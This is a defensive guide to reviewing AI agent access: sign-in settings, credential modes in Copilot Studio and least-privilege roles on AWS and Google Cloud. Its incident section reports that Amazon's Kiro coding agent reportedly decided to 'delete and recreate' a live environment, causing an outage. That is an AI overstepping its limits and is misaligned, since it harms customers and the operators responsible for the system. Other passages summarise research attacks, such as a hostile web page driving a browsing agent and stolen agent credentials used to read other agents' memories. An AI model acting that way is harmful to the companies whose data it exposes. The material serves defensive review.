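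kagent, an open-source framework for running agents on Kubernetes, meets only half of the definition when first installed. It has no sign-in by default but isn't open to the internet. If a company exposes it, perhaps so that staff can use it from home, anonymous visitors can ask its agents to start malicious programs with high privileges or hand over the keys to the company's AI services. The agents would be doing their normal job, since kagent includes one for operating the cluster. Microsoft describes what attackers could do in this case but reports no actual attack on kagent, and it mentions no change by the maintainers. In February 2026, Walker (2026), a contributor to the project, proposed an optional sign-in mode that would leave unauthenticated access as the default.

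Microsoft's own AutoGen Studio, a low-code tool for prototyping teams of agents, also comes without authentication and isn't public by default. On an exposed copy, a stranger could alter the agents, add malicious ones or read the keys for linked AI services. Microsoft found such keys displayed in plain text on a publicly accessible installation. It reports no attack on AutoGen Studio and no change to the default, and describes the product as a research prototype that developers should run in an isolated environment. That warning is fair, but people tend to keep using prototypes once they depend on them.

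Remote MCP servers are a broader problem because no single maintainer can fix them all. The protocol supports authorisation but doesn't enforce it, so each server's builder has to add it. Microsoft saw several servers on the internet that let anyone interact directly with ticketing systems, HR systems and private code repositories without authentication. Even if a company puts a strict sign-in check on its agent, strangers may still be able to use the agent's tools by connecting to the MCP server directly.

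Microsoft reports that 15% of remote MCP servers allow unauthenticated access to sensitive internal data and operations, and that misconfigurations account for more than half of the exploitations of cloud-native workloads. Both figures come from the combined, anonymised signals of Defender for Cloud, a security product that Microsoft sells. Microsoft doesn't give the number of servers or incidents, the period, or the test for "sensitive", and companies that use the product may differ from those that don't. The second figure covers every kind of misconfiguration across all cloud software, not just AI applications, so it doesn't show how many attacks on agents succeed because of missing sign-in. The 15% figure is more useful, at least as a reason to test every MCP server before release.

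### Why signing in is not enough

A setting can establish who someone is (authentication) without checking whether that person may use the agent (authorisation). In Copilot Studio, whether this happens depends on a combination of options that look much alike.

| Sign-in setting | Who can chat | Does the sharing list limit this? |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | Anyone with the link | No |
| Authenticate with Microsoft (default) | People on the sharing list | Yes |
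| Manual sign-in with Entra ID, required at the start | People on the sharing list | Yes |
| Manual sign-in with Entra ID, not required at the start | Anyone, until the conversation reaches a topic that needs sign-in | No |
| Manual sign-in with another provider, required at the start | Anyone who can sign in through that provider | No |

The last row is the easiest to misjudge because the sign-in page makes the agent look protected. If the provider is the company's own sign-in service, every employee may get in, including those the maker wanted to exclude. If it is Google or Facebook, the agent may accept people with no connection to the company.

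An agent that requires sign-in can still reveal a little information to outsiders. Microsoft's *The Admin Control That Closes the Door Before "Hello"* (June 2026) explained that manual sign-in lets anyone open a conversation and see the sign-in message, which the maker can edit. A message such as "Sign in to ask about the Leeds site closure" would tell a stranger about the closure. Administrators can prevent this with "Require Microsoft authentication", the strictest setting of the preview control on sign-in options. With this setting, an outsider using Direct Line gets an error before any content appears.

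High-code services can have the same problem. Microsoft attributes the open MCP servers to designs in which the server carries out every action with its own access rather than the user's. Adding a sign-in page to such an HR server would keep out strangers, but any employee who signed in could still read everyone's file.

### Why an internal address is weak protection

Teams often don't require sign-in because a service has only an internal address. On a company network, that address may be open to every employee and contractor, and to any attacker who has taken over one machine. Localhost, the narrowest internal address, accepts connections only from the same computer. It seems safe because outsiders can't connect to it directly.

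Accepting connections only from the same computer can fail to protect a service if an agent on that computer browses the web. Microsoft (2026) demonstrated this in June with a development version of AutoGen Studio, whose MCP interface had this restriction. If a browsing agent on the computer opened a hostile web page, code in the page counted as local and could start programs under the developer's account without the developer doing anything further. Microsoft writes that "localhost stops being a trust boundary" when an agent can both browse the open web and reach privileged local services.

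Turning on sign-in wouldn't have protected AutoGen Studio's MCP interface. The general sign-in check skipped that interface because the developers expected the interface to run its own check, which it never did. The rest of the application required sign-in when it was turned on, so anyone who tested only the main page would have concluded that everything was protected.

The maintainers put the interface behind the normal sign-in check and stopped it from accepting start-up commands in the connection request. The vulnerable code never appeared in a published package, so the fault affected only developers who had built the tool from its public source code before the fix. Microsoft demonstrated the attack in a controlled test and reported no victims. Although the fault was a software flaw, its lesson also applies to settings. Internal services need their own sign-in, and a browsing agent should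 run under a separate account or on a separate machine from the services it could misuse.

### Trying every entrance

The dependable way to check who can reach an agent is to try each access route. The settings pages aren't enough, because the options interact and some routes don't appear there. Change logs can also be incomplete. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that for at least four weeks in 2025 the platform did not log certain changes to agents' sharing and authentication. Microsoft fixed this by October 2025, but in March 2026 two of the four kinds of event Datadog had reported were again sometimes missing from the logs.

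The reviewer first uses the channels page, triggers, deployment files and tool list to list the ways to reach the agent, and writes down what should happen with each one. Doing this before the test makes it harder to explain away a surprising result. The table shows the expected results for an agent that only the payroll team should use. A real agent will have only some of these access routes.

| Entrance | Outside account | Ordinary employee's account | What often goes wrong |
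|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | No access | No access | The maker shared the agent with everyone |
| Demo website | Refusal before any content appears | Refusal | Sign-in is still off after a demo |
| Chat on an internal web page, and its direct link | Refusal at both | Refusal at both | The page needs sign-in but the link doesn't |
| Direct Line | Error | Error | The agent accepts anyone who knows its ID |
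| Mailbox that starts the agent | Agent doesn't start | Agent doesn't start | Any email sets it off |
| Network address of a coded agent | No connection | Refusal | One path skips the sign-in check |
| MCP server | No connection | Refusal | The server accepts every caller, or every employee |

The outside account should be a personal one with no link to the company. The reviewer should also try each web entry point without signing in, using a private browser window to keep a saved sign-in from affecting the result. The employee's account should belong to someone with no special rights and no part in building the agent, because the access that makers and administrators have hides the fault. A member of the payroll team should try the agent as well, to confirm that the restrictions haven't locked out the people who need it.

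After opening the chat window, the tester should ask the agent for a harmless marker that its maker has placed in a knowledge file, because some agents greet everyone and refuse only later, while others never refuse. For a coded agent, the tester should call every path the service offers, once from outside the company network and once from another machine inside it.

Testing too soon after a settings change can give false results. Even after the maker publishes a new sign-in option, existing chats may continue with the old version. Copilot Studio also has a separate switch, "Require secured access", which makes websites and apps present a secret or a temporary token before they can connect. Changes to this switch don't need to be published, but they can take up to two hours to take effect. A tester who tries the demo link ten minutes after a change may still get in although the switch is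 now on, or be blocked although it is now off.

For each attempt, the tester should record the date, the agent's version, the account and the result. If any result is unexpected, the maker corrects the setting and the tester repeats the whole list, because one change can affect several ways to reach the agent. For example, when SPGuides' testers selected "No authentication" on one type of agent, the demo website appeared among its channels without a further click.

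## Checking whose credentials the agent uses

Even when only the right people can reach an agent, it may show them records they have no right to see. When an agent calls a tool, the system behind the tool checks the credentials sent with the request. These may belong to the user, the agent's maker, the agent or whoever created a key. One agent can use different credentials for different tools, so the reviewer has to check each tool separately.

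### One request under four arrangements

Suppose a sales trainee opens an agent in Teams and asks for a customer's credit limit. The figure is in a database that account managers can read but trainees can't. The agent's maker is an account manager.

With end-user credentials, the trainee must sign in to the database before the agent can query it, unless they already have a session the agent can use. A Microsoft training lab describes this sign-in process for an MCP server. The user signs in through Entra ID, which sends a code to Copilot Studio. Copilot Studio exchanges the code and its own credentials for an access token (a temporary pass in the user's name) and attaches the token to its requests. In the credit-limit example, the database checks the trainee's rights, rejects the request, and records the trainee's name in its log.

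With maker credentials, the account manager signs in once while building the agent, and the agent uses that connection for everyone. The trainee's question reaches the database as a request from the account manager, so the database returns the credit limit. The log records the lookup under the account manager's name, even though the trainee asked the question.

With a service identity, the agent signs in as itself. Its account must be able to read credit limits because account managers need the agent to look them up. The trainee therefore gets the figure too, unless the tool separately checks who is asking. The database log shows the agent's name, so an investigator would have to match the request time with the agent's conversation logs to find the trainee.

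A key pasted into the agent's instructions or code works like a shared password. The database checks what the key allows and logs the key's owner or the application it belongs to. Storing the key in a connector doesn't solve this. According to Waxell, which sells a gateway between agents and their tools, Copilot Studio gives each user a separate connection, but with an API-key connector all the connections use the same key, so the gateway can't tell the users apart. Anyone who copies the key can also query the database without going through the agent.

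| Arrangement | Whose rights the database tests | Name in the database log | Does the trainee get the figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-user credentials | The trainee's | The trainee | No |
| Maker credentials | The maker's | The maker | Yes |
| Service identity | The agent's | The agent | Yes, unless the tool checks who is asking |
| Pasted key | The key's | The key's owner or application | Yes |

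The table assumes that the receiving system checks credentials, but some don't. *Copilot Studio* (Gomez, 2026) describes a conference demo in which three agents get business data from an MCP server that Gomez wrote. The server has no authentication, so it doesn't check anyone's access rights, whichever credentials the maker selects in Copilot Studio.

### How maker credentials spread one person's access

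In BeyondTrust's example, the Jira bot reads Jira through its maker's account and answers anyone who can use it on Slack, including guest contractors. The contractors don't need Jira accounts, and nobody has changed a permission in Jira, so an administrator who checks Jira's user list will find nothing wrong. Obsidian Security, which also sells security products, gives a similar example in which a user with no access to Salesforce gets Salesforce records from an agent.

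The choice of channel can lead a maker to choose this setting. According to Microsoft, tools can use end-user credentials in Teams, SharePoint and custom websites, but not on Azure Bot Service channels (which include Slack), the demo website or mobile apps. A maker who builds the Jira bot for Teams and then adds Slack may find that the Jira tool stops working there, and switching to maker credentials is the quickest fix. Safer options are to leave the tool off Slack or to connect it through an account that can read only projects open to everyone.

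Makers often have a sensible reason for sharing their access. Duffy (2026), on a Microsoft support forum, wanted colleagues to get answers from ServiceNow, a system for managing IT requests, and thought Duffy's own read-only access was enough. Read-only access prevents changes, but it doesn't keep information private. If a maker can read requests from the HR department, everyone who uses the agent can read them too.

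If an agent uses its maker's credentials and the maker's account can make changes, users can make those changes in the maker's name. This can defeat separation of duties, the rule that no one person should control every step of a sensitive process. For example, a company may require one employee to enter a payment and another to approve it. If the approver builds an agent on their own credentials and shares it with the first employee, the first employee can both enter and approve a payment.

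MCP tools increase the risk because a single server can offer many functions. A maker who adds a server to look up customer records may also give the agent functions that edit or delete them, all running with the maker's rights. Microsoft considers this one of the more severe cases.

Maker credentials are reasonable when the data isn't sensitive. Microsoft recommends them for low-risk uses, such as looking up the weather forecast or a support team's phone number, and end-user credentials for data that only some people may see. Makers who are unsure can ask themselves whether they would be happy to email everything the connection can read to everyone the agent is shared with.

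End-user credentials are better for most agents that people chat with, but they have drawbacks. Each user needs an account in every connected system and may have to sign in several times. Microsoft warns that an agent may work for its maker and fail for others because each person needs their own connection. These credentials also give little protection when the user has wide access. If a finance director asks an agent to summarise an email that contains a prompt injection, the agent's tools can do whatever the director's account allows.

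### Agents that run without a user

Scheduled and background agents, such as one that sends overdue-invoice reminders every morning, run with no user present to sign in. End-user credentials require a live sign-in for each tool call, so Microsoft warns that these agents fail if an administrator blocks maker-provided credentials. *Secure Authentication for Autonomous Agents in Copilot Studio* advises makers to use maker-provided credentials for these agents and to restrict them to well-defined, non-sensitive operations.

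In Copilot Studio, though, "maker-provided" credentials can be an application's own account, which Entra calls a service principal, instead of the maker's personal sign-in. 365 Community's *Secure Your MCP Server with Service Principal Authentication for Copilot Studio* shows how a maker can connect an MCP server through a service principal and then select "Maker provided" as the credentials to use. A reviewer who sees this label has to open the connection to see which account it uses.

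An unattended agent should use a service identity. A person's access rights change with their job, so if the reminder agent uses its maker's account and the maker becomes finance manager, the agent can read the payroll. If the maker leaves and the IT department disables the account, the reminders stop. A service identity can be given access to only the invoice table, and it keeps working when staff change. It also makes clear which log entries belong to the agent.

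A service identity needs its own owner, though, and can easily be given too large a role, which the reviewer checks in the next step. Anyone who can start the agent also benefits from the service identity's access. If an email triggers the agent and the agent replies with account details, the sender receives data they couldn't access themselves. For agents that people chat with, Microsoft advises makers to use each user's sign-in when a request needs that person's data, and a service principal when it concerns the whole organisation.

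Copilot Studio also creates an identity in Entra for each agent, which reviewers can easily mistake for the account that reads the data. KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* reported on 30 November 2026 that every new agent now gets one and that customers can't opt out. Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio* explains that the agent uses this identity to communicate with channels and services. When the maker publishes the agent, Copilot Studio gives the identity permissions that list the connectors the agent may call, but these permissions don't grant access to mail or files. An agent can therefore have its own identity in Entra while its Jira connection still runs on the maker's account.

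The list of permissions also omits custom connectors and MCP servers. Administrators can set conditions on the identity, such as permitted network locations, but Microsoft currently enforces these only when the agent runs in Teams.

In October 2026, Microsoft announced accounts for agents that belong to the organisation and outlast any one employee's role (Moore, 2026, *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive*). Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?*, from November, adds that supported agents can have their own Microsoft 365 account and use Teams and Outlook. It tells administrators to distinguish between an agent's identity, an agent acting on behalf of a user and an agent's user account, because access works differently in each case. To read data in Dataverse, the Power Platform's database, an agent needs an "agent user" with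 suitable security roles. Microsoft describes this feature as a preview and advises against using previews in production.

Developers of coded agents have to set up the service identity themselves. The options Microsoft lists include a managed identity and a client secret. With a managed identity, the cloud service gives the agent temporary tokens, so the developer has no password to look after. A client secret is a password for the application, which the developer has to store.

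### Which credentials Copilot Studio selects by default

Sources disagree about which credentials a new Copilot Studio tool uses by default. Microsoft's documentation says that connectors and flows default to end-user credentials, and that a security scan warns makers who switch to their own. An older Microsoft page, *Use Power Platform connectors (preview) in Copilot Studio*, gives the same default for connectors. However, BeyondTrust found that Copilot Studio "often selects" maker credentials when someone sets up a tool. Microsoft's February 2026 list of misconfigurations supports both positions, first describing maker credentials as the default for "certain tools", which it doesn't name, and then stating that tools use end-user credentials by default.

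The few reports from makers fit the documentation better. In January 2026, Duffy's agent asked each user for their own connection until Duffy selected maker credentials by hand. In a post before the one about the MCP server, Gomez (2026) examined the demo agents' exported files and found that every MCP call ran under the signed-in user's connection. These are only two cases, and Gomez may have chosen that setting. Obsidian Security writes that agents typically run on their creator's credentials, but this would be true even with user credentials as the default if enough makers switched to their own.

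The word "default" may cause some of the confusion, because Microsoft also writes that both types of credentials are enabled by default, meaning that makers may choose either one. Tools that use a service principal or run without a user need a stored connection, which Copilot Studio labels as maker-provided. These could be the "certain tools" in Microsoft's list, although Microsoft doesn't confirm this.

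As of late 2026, the evidence favours end-user credentials as the default for connectors and flows, but it doesn't settle the question for every type of tool. Microsoft has planned a check that would stop people from sharing agents that rely on maker credentials. It scheduled the preview for 24 July 2026, according to a Microsoft notice reprinted by itelio, and the full release for September, according to its roadmap entry (Microsoft, 2026). That entry, published on 1 July, listed the feature as in development, so reviewers should confirm that it is active before they rely on it. A separate control lets administrators block maker credentials, but according to itelio it is off by default.

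A reviewer doesn't need to resolve the dispute, because the maker may have changed the setting. Each tool has a "Credentials to use" option under its additional details. The reviewer should copy that option's value into the agent's record, along with the name of the account that any stored connection uses.

### Keys in instructions and code

Makers usually paste in a key, token or database connection string to get a test working. Because the agent then works, nothing reminds them to remove the secret before release. In a low-code agent, the secret may be in the instructions, a topic or the settings of a web request. In a coded agent, it is often in the source code or a settings file stored alongside the code.

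More people can read these places than the maker may expect. In Copilot Studio, every co-author and anyone who receives an exported copy of the agent can copy the key. The model also processes any key in the instructions, and a user may be able to get the model to repeat it. For a coded agent, everyone with access to the code repository can read the key. Deleting it from the latest version doesn't remove it from the repository's history, developers' laptops or program packages the team has already built.

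A secret store, such as Microsoft's Azure Key Vault, keeps the key outside the agent. The maker puts a reference to the key in the agent's settings, and the platform fetches the key when a tool needs it. A coded agent signs in to the store with its service identity, receives the key and uses it to call the other system. A co-author or developer then sees only the reference, unless they have permission to read the store. The security team can replace the key in one place and see which accounts have read it.

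The store doesn't reduce what the key allows. If a key can read the whole customer database, the trainee can still get a credit limit through the agent, and the database still can't distinguish the trainee from an account manager. After fetching the key, the program must also keep it out of the program's logs and the model's input. Where the other system accepts a managed identity, developers can avoid these problems by using one instead of a key.

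When a reviewer finds a pasted key, the owner should create a new one in the store, switch the agent to it and cancel the old one. Moving the old key into the store would leave every earlier copy valid.

### A test with two accounts

The reviewer can confirm the settings by having two people of different rank, such as the trainee and an account manager who didn't build the credit-limit agent, make the same request. Testing with the maker's own account won't show which credentials the agent uses, because end-user and maker credentials give the maker the same result. Gomez recommends checking whether somebody other than the maker can complete the whole task with their own identity, but admits that nobody had yet done this with the demo agents.

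1. The reviewer picks a record that the account manager may read and the trainee may not. It should exist only in the connected database, because the agent could show both testers an uploaded copy.
2. Both testers try to open the record directly in the database. If the trainee succeeds, the database's own permissions are wrong, and the owner has to correct them first.
3. Each tester asks the agent for the record in a new conversation, on the channel that real users will have. Copilot Studio's Test panel isn't a substitute, since Microsoft notes that people can run automated flows there without having access to them.
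4. The reviewer finds both requests in the database log and writes down whose name appears.
5. The testers repeat the exercise for every other tool, using a dummy record for tools that make changes.

| Trainee | Account manager | Name in the log | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | Gets the record | Each tester's own | End-user credentials work as intended |
| Gets the record | Gets the record | The maker | Maker credentials |
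| Gets the record | Gets the record | The agent | A service identity, with no check on who is asking |
| Gets the record | Gets the record | A key's owner or another application | A shared key |
| No record | No record | None | A missing connection, or a channel that doesn't support end-user credentials |
| No record | Gets the record | The agent | A service identity, with a check somewhere before the database |

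The log matters because a refusal in the chat window may come from the model rather than the database. For the last row of the table, the reviewer has to find out where the check is. If the tool's code compares the caller's verified identity with a list of account managers, the trainee can't get around the check by rephrasing the question, as they could if it were only an instruction to the model.

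If an agent starts when an email arrives, both testers can send it the same email and compare the replies. An agent that runs only on a timer has no callers to compare, so the reviewer starts one run and checks that the log shows the service identity, not an employee's name.

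## Checking how much the agent's permissions allow

After identifying the account an agent uses, the reviewer works out the agent's effective permissions and compares them with what the task needs. An agent that files invoices may have its own service identity and still be able to read every document its company stores in the cloud.

### Working out effective permissions

For each account found in the credentials check, the reviewer lists what it can read, change and delete in every connected system. The list has to include inherited permissions, which are easy to miss. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* explains how an administrator can give a role to all the agents in a project, or in the whole organisation, with one command. The grant also covers agents created later, so a maker who deploys one months afterwards may not know it has the role.

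An agent can also have indirect access. On Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an agent can use a code interpreter, a closed environment for running programs that the model writes. The interpreter has its own role, so an agent with no access to the customer database may still reach it by running code in an interpreter that has access. Calling another agent can have the same effect.

An agent's tool list doesn't limit what its permissions allow. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* warns that any code running in the agent's virtual machine can obtain the credentials of the agent's role. If an agent's only tool looks up exchange rates but its role can delete files, an attacker who runs code in its virtual machine can delete files.

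The reviewer then subtracts whatever other rules block. On AWS, an explicit "deny" overrides every "allow".

The table shows the result for the invoice agent, assuming it runs on AWS and only prepares entries for the accounts staff to post.

| What the agent can do | Source of the access | What the task needs | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every storage bucket in the account | A general read-only policy on its role | One folder of invoices | Name the folder |
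| Download every program package in the account | A role that a deployment tool created | Its own package | Name the package's repository |
| Read and change every agent's memory | The same role | Its own memory | Name the memory store |
| Run code in every interpreter | The same role | Nothing | Remove |
| Create, edit and delete accounting entries | The account behind the accounting tool | Creating drafts | Remove the rest |
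| Call language models and write logs | The same role | One model and its own logs | Name both |

Makers often fill in the third column with things the agent might need one day. The purpose in the agent's record should settle those cases. If the record doesn't mention editing entries, the agent doesn't need permission to edit them.

The method is the same for a low-code agent, although the permissions are in different places. For each connection, the reviewer looks up the account it uses in the connected system, for example in Jira's project settings.

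### A wildcard policy beside a scoped one

An AWS policy is a list of statements, each of which allows or denies certain actions on certain resources. An asterisk is a wildcard that matches any text. The two statements below control which program packages an agent's role may download. They follow AWS's *Runtime Permissions*, which includes the wildcard version in the role for running an agent and recommends the scoped version for production. The region, account number and agent name are invented.

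| Line | Wildcard policy | Scoped policy | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | `Allow` | `Allow` | The statement gives a permission |
| Action | `ecr:BatchGetImage` and `ecr:GetDownloadUrlForLayer` | The same | The role may request a package and download its parts from ECR, where AWS customers store program packages |
| Resource | `arn:aws:ecr:eu-west-2:111122223333:repository/*` | `arn:aws:ecr:eu-west-2:111122223333:repository/bedrock-agentcore-invoice-agent` | The packages the statement covers |

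The resource line is an address that gives, after the prefix, the service (ECR), the region (London), the company's account number and the repository. The two policies differ only in the repository. With the asterisk, the role can download every package the company keeps in that region, including programs unrelated to AI and any that colleagues add later. The scoped version covers one repository. The agent starts and works normally under either policy, so a demonstration won't reveal the difference.

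Actions can have wildcards too. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* lists `s3:*` as a common mistake. That permission allows every action in AWS's storage service, from listing files to deleting buckets.

Some asterisks are harmless. AWS's role for running an agent can send performance measurements for any resource, but a condition limits them to AgentCore's own category. The action that obtains a sign-in token for ECR has an asterisk even in AWS's narrower policies, because AWS can't tie that action to one repository. Asterisks at the end of a name need more care, because a pattern such as `invoice-*` also matches an agent called `invoice-archive`.

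AWS advises customers in its security guide to avoid wildcard resources, but in December 2026 its *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* still offered a role template with `repository/*`. Anyone who follows the instructions and fills in only the region, account number and agent name gives the agent access to every package in that account and region.

Wildcards also grant more unnecessary access as the number of agents grows. Suppose a company runs 20 agents in one account, each with a memory store that holds its past conversations. If wildcards let every agent read every store, the company has granted 20 × 20 = 400 read permissions. The agents need only 20 of these, one each for their own store, so the other 380 are unnecessary.

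An attacker who takes over one agent gets access to 20 stores under the wildcard and one under the scoped policy. A 21st agent would add 41 pairs under the wildcard, since it could read all 21 stores and the 20 older agents could read its store. Under the scoped policy, it would add one pair. The count treats all stores as equal, although conversations with an HR agent are more sensitive than room bookings. With the wildcard, as soon as an HR agent is deployed, every other agent can read its conversations without anyone having decided that they should.

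### The roles that AWS's starter toolkit created

In April 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a default of this kind in the AgentCore starter toolkit. The toolkit is an AWS program that lets makers set up everything an agent needs with a few commands, including a memory store, a package repository and a role. If the maker doesn't supply a role, the toolkit creates one.

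The permissions in that role extended across the company's AWS account. An agent with the role could:

- read and change the memory of any other agent
- run code in any code interpreter, with that interpreter's permissions
- download any program package from ECR
- start any other agent.

The researchers deployed an agent with this role and used its permissions to download another agent's package, which contained the identifier of that agent's memory store. The role already allowed access to every store, so the main obstacle had been not knowing the identifier. An attacker who had it could read the other agent's conversations or plant false information in its memory.

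The study assumes the attacker already controls an agent, and Unit 42 reports no real victims. Torkura (2026), in *AgentCore or AgentSore*, reproduced the result in June for Mitigant, a company that sells simulated attacks. All four kinds of access worked between two test agents in a real AWS account. Torkura also found that AWS's audit log, CloudTrail, doesn't record by default when someone reads or changes agents' memories. With extra logging switched on, it recorded that a change had occurred but hid the content. A company that used the default role may therefore not be able to tell whether anyone misused it.

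Unit 42 reported the problem to AWS on 17 November 2025 and received clarifications on 28 January 2026. AWS acknowledged that the roles don't follow least privilege, said they "should never be used in a production system", and added a warning to its documentation. The study mentions no change to the permissions.

AWS now recommends a newer program, the AgentCore CLI, for new projects. But AWS tells customers not to use the CLI's generated policies in production, because they too grant broad access.

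Broad permissions are defensible in a kit for experiments. But AWS's warning in the documentation only helps people who read it, and the toolkit appeals to developers who want to skip that reading. The warning also leaves existing roles unchanged. Reviewers can find the roles that the toolkit creates for running agents by looking for names that begin with `AmazonBedrockAgentCoreSDKRuntime`, and an agent that still has one isn't ready for release.

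### The default account in Google's Agent Engine

*Double Agents* (Palo Alto Networks Unit 42, March 2026) describes a similar default in Vertex AI Agent Engine, a Google Cloud service that hosts coded agents. By default, an agent there ran under a *service agent*, an account that Google creates and manages in the customer's project. Makers don't create this account themselves, so they have little reason to check what it can do.

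The agent's account could read every file in every Cloud Storage bucket in the project. To show this, the researchers built an agent with a tool that revealed the account's credentials, then used those credentials outside the agent. They also downloaded private program packages that Google uses to run the service, and found deployment files in a project that Google manages. One file named a restricted Google bucket, which they tried to open but couldn't.

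The credentials' list of permitted Google services included Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and customers couldn't edit it. The list didn't by itself give access to email, because reading a mailbox also requires a separate permission that Google doesn't grant by default. The researchers criticised the broad list but didn't read any mail. They also wrote the agent's code, so the study applies to malicious or compromised agents and isn't evidence that an ordinary user could get the same files by asking for them.

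Shparaga and Hasson (2026), researchers at the security firm XM Cyber, had reported the same default in January in *Double Agent*. They showed that someone with permission to update an agent could replace its code and gain the service agent's access, which included chat sessions, agents' memories and stored files. Google told them the service was "working as intended".

This finding means anyone who can edit an agent effectively has all its permissions, so the reviewer should compare the list of editors with the data the agent can read. AWS has a stricter rule for its own service: an agent's role should have no more privileges than the people who can call the agent. If trainees can use the agent, its role should be able to read only what they can.

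After Unit 42 shared its results, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts the service uses and recommended that customers replace the default account with their own. It also confirmed that the service agent can't alter the packages Google uses in production. SecurityWeek's *Google Addresses Vertex Security Issues After Researchers Weaponize AI Agents* describes the same response. Google has also changed how developers deploy agents, so the researchers' test code may no longer work.

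Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* now recommends a separate identity for each agent. At first, this identity can only write logs, call models and use the agent's own sessions, memories and sandboxes. Google Cloud also ties the identity's credentials to the place where the agent runs, so they should fail if someone copies them elsewhere, as the researchers did. If the maker doesn't choose an identity, the agent still gets the shared service agent.

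A custom service account is a third option. Its permissions can be narrow, but if 20 agents share the account, it needs the permissions of all 20. The Identity column of Google's Deployments page shows which account an agent uses. An address containing `gcp-sa-aiplatform-re` belongs to the default service agent.

### The Cost Explorer interruption

Wide permissions can cause harm without an attacker. In December 2025, customers in one AWS region lost access to Cost Explorer, which shows their AWS spending. Engineers had been using Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. Amazon and people who spoke to the Financial Times disagree about the cause.

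Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises the newspaper's account, which relies on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers let Kiro make certain changes, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage lasted 13 hours and mainly affected China. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper also reported that Amazon's AI tools had an operator's permissions and that nobody else had to review their changes.

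Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It describes the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions and prompting no customer inquiries. It told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected". The newspaper's sources described a second AI-related disruption, which Amazon says never affected AWS. Amazon has since required peer review for access to production systems.

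The two accounts are largely compatible, because the newspaper's sources describe what the agent did with its access and Amazon explains why the agent had it. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion.

If Amazon is right, the reviewer should check the permissions of the person whose sign-in the agent uses, including any they have forgotten. A request for authorisation is useful, but it doesn't reduce those permissions.

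If the newspaper's sources are right, the reviewer also has to consider what an agent might do that a person in the same role wouldn't. Few engineers would delete a live system to make a small change, even if their permissions allow it. AWS made this argument on its own security blog, writing that developers often have broad permissions because human judgement acts as a safeguard, and that an agent that inherits those permissions works without that judgement and at machine speed. This weakens Amazon's argument that any tool could have caused the interruption, since an agent may be more likely to cause one than another tool with the same role.

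Both accounts support the same fix, which is to make sure neither the agent nor the engineer can delete a production system alone. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that nobody should have that much access without peer review, whether or not AI is involved.

The argument resumed after later outages at Amazon, though the reporting on them doesn't establish what happened in December. Fortune (2026) reported in March that an internal document had cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before the meeting to discuss it. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI wasn't the cause.

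Amazon's case isn't unique. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the data security company Cyera collected 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. The figure doesn't measure how often agents do this, but accidental deletion belongs in a review.

### Files that too many people can already open

An agent can also expose data because permissions were already too wide before anyone built it. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) opens with a comic video in which an employee, Brenda, asks Microsoft 365 Copilot to help write her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a confidential restructuring file and suggests she plan for her job ending in February.

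Brenda is fictional, but real companies have this problem. Microsoft says that Copilot only shows people company data they already have permission to view. In many companies, people have permission to view far more than anyone intended, because of sites open to all staff, public links and group memberships that nobody has reviewed for years. Microsoft says this oversharing is one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot, and publishes a plan for fixing it.

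The evidence of actual leaks is weak. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, told John that the company had seen "many cases" of agents revealing information to employees who shouldn't have had it, but he gave no figures, and Zenity sells products that monitor agents. His explanation is still convincing. The restructuring file was open to everyone, but an employee might once have needed hours to find it, and most people would have given up. An agent searches quickly and doesn't get tired, so it makes such files easy to find.

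An agent that uses the end user's credentials can still reveal confidential files that have been shared too widely, so the reviewer has to check who can open them. One way is to sign in as an ordinary employee and search the sites the agent reads for words such as "salary", "disciplinary" and "restructuring". If a confidential file turns up, its owner should correct the sharing settings. Telling the agent not to discuss redundancies would still leave the file open to every employee and every other agent.

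Cleaning up a large company's files can take months. Until it is done, the maker can limit the agent to a few folders that someone has checked. An agent that answers questions about travel expenses needs the expenses policy and perhaps a list of rates, but not the rest of the finance department's site.

Labels that mark documents as confidential provide some extra protection, but they can fail. In February 2026, Microsoft acknowledged that a code error had let Copilot Chat summarise emails with such labels, despite company policies that should have blocked it. The error, which was not a misconfiguration, affected emails in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft said it had dealt with the problem.

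### Building up permissions from nothing

A broad role is hard to trim because nobody can be sure which permissions the agent depends on. AWS recommends starting with no permissions and adding only what each task requires.

The maker gives the agent a role with no permissions and runs it through its tasks in a test environment. When the cloud service refuses a request, the maker checks whether the task needs that access and, if so, allows only that action on that resource. AWS warns against granting access after every error without asking whether the request was legitimate. If the service stops an invoice agent from opening the payroll folder, the maker should find out why the agent tried to open it.

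The tests need to include rare tasks, such as issuing credit notes and preparing the year-end accounts. Otherwise the agent may fail when one of these tasks comes up, and someone under pressure may attach a broad policy to get it running again. Policy analysers can draft a narrower role from the agent's past activity, but they will miss any rare tasks it hasn't yet performed.

The next step is to set a ceiling, which limits the agent even if someone later widens its role. On AWS this is a *permissions boundary*. The boundary grants nothing itself, and the role can use a permission only if the boundary also allows it:

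| Action | Role's policy | Boundary | Can the agent do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | Allows | Allows | Yes |
| Save draft entries | Doesn't allow | Allows | No, until someone adds it to the policy |
| Delete invoices | Allows | Doesn't allow | No |

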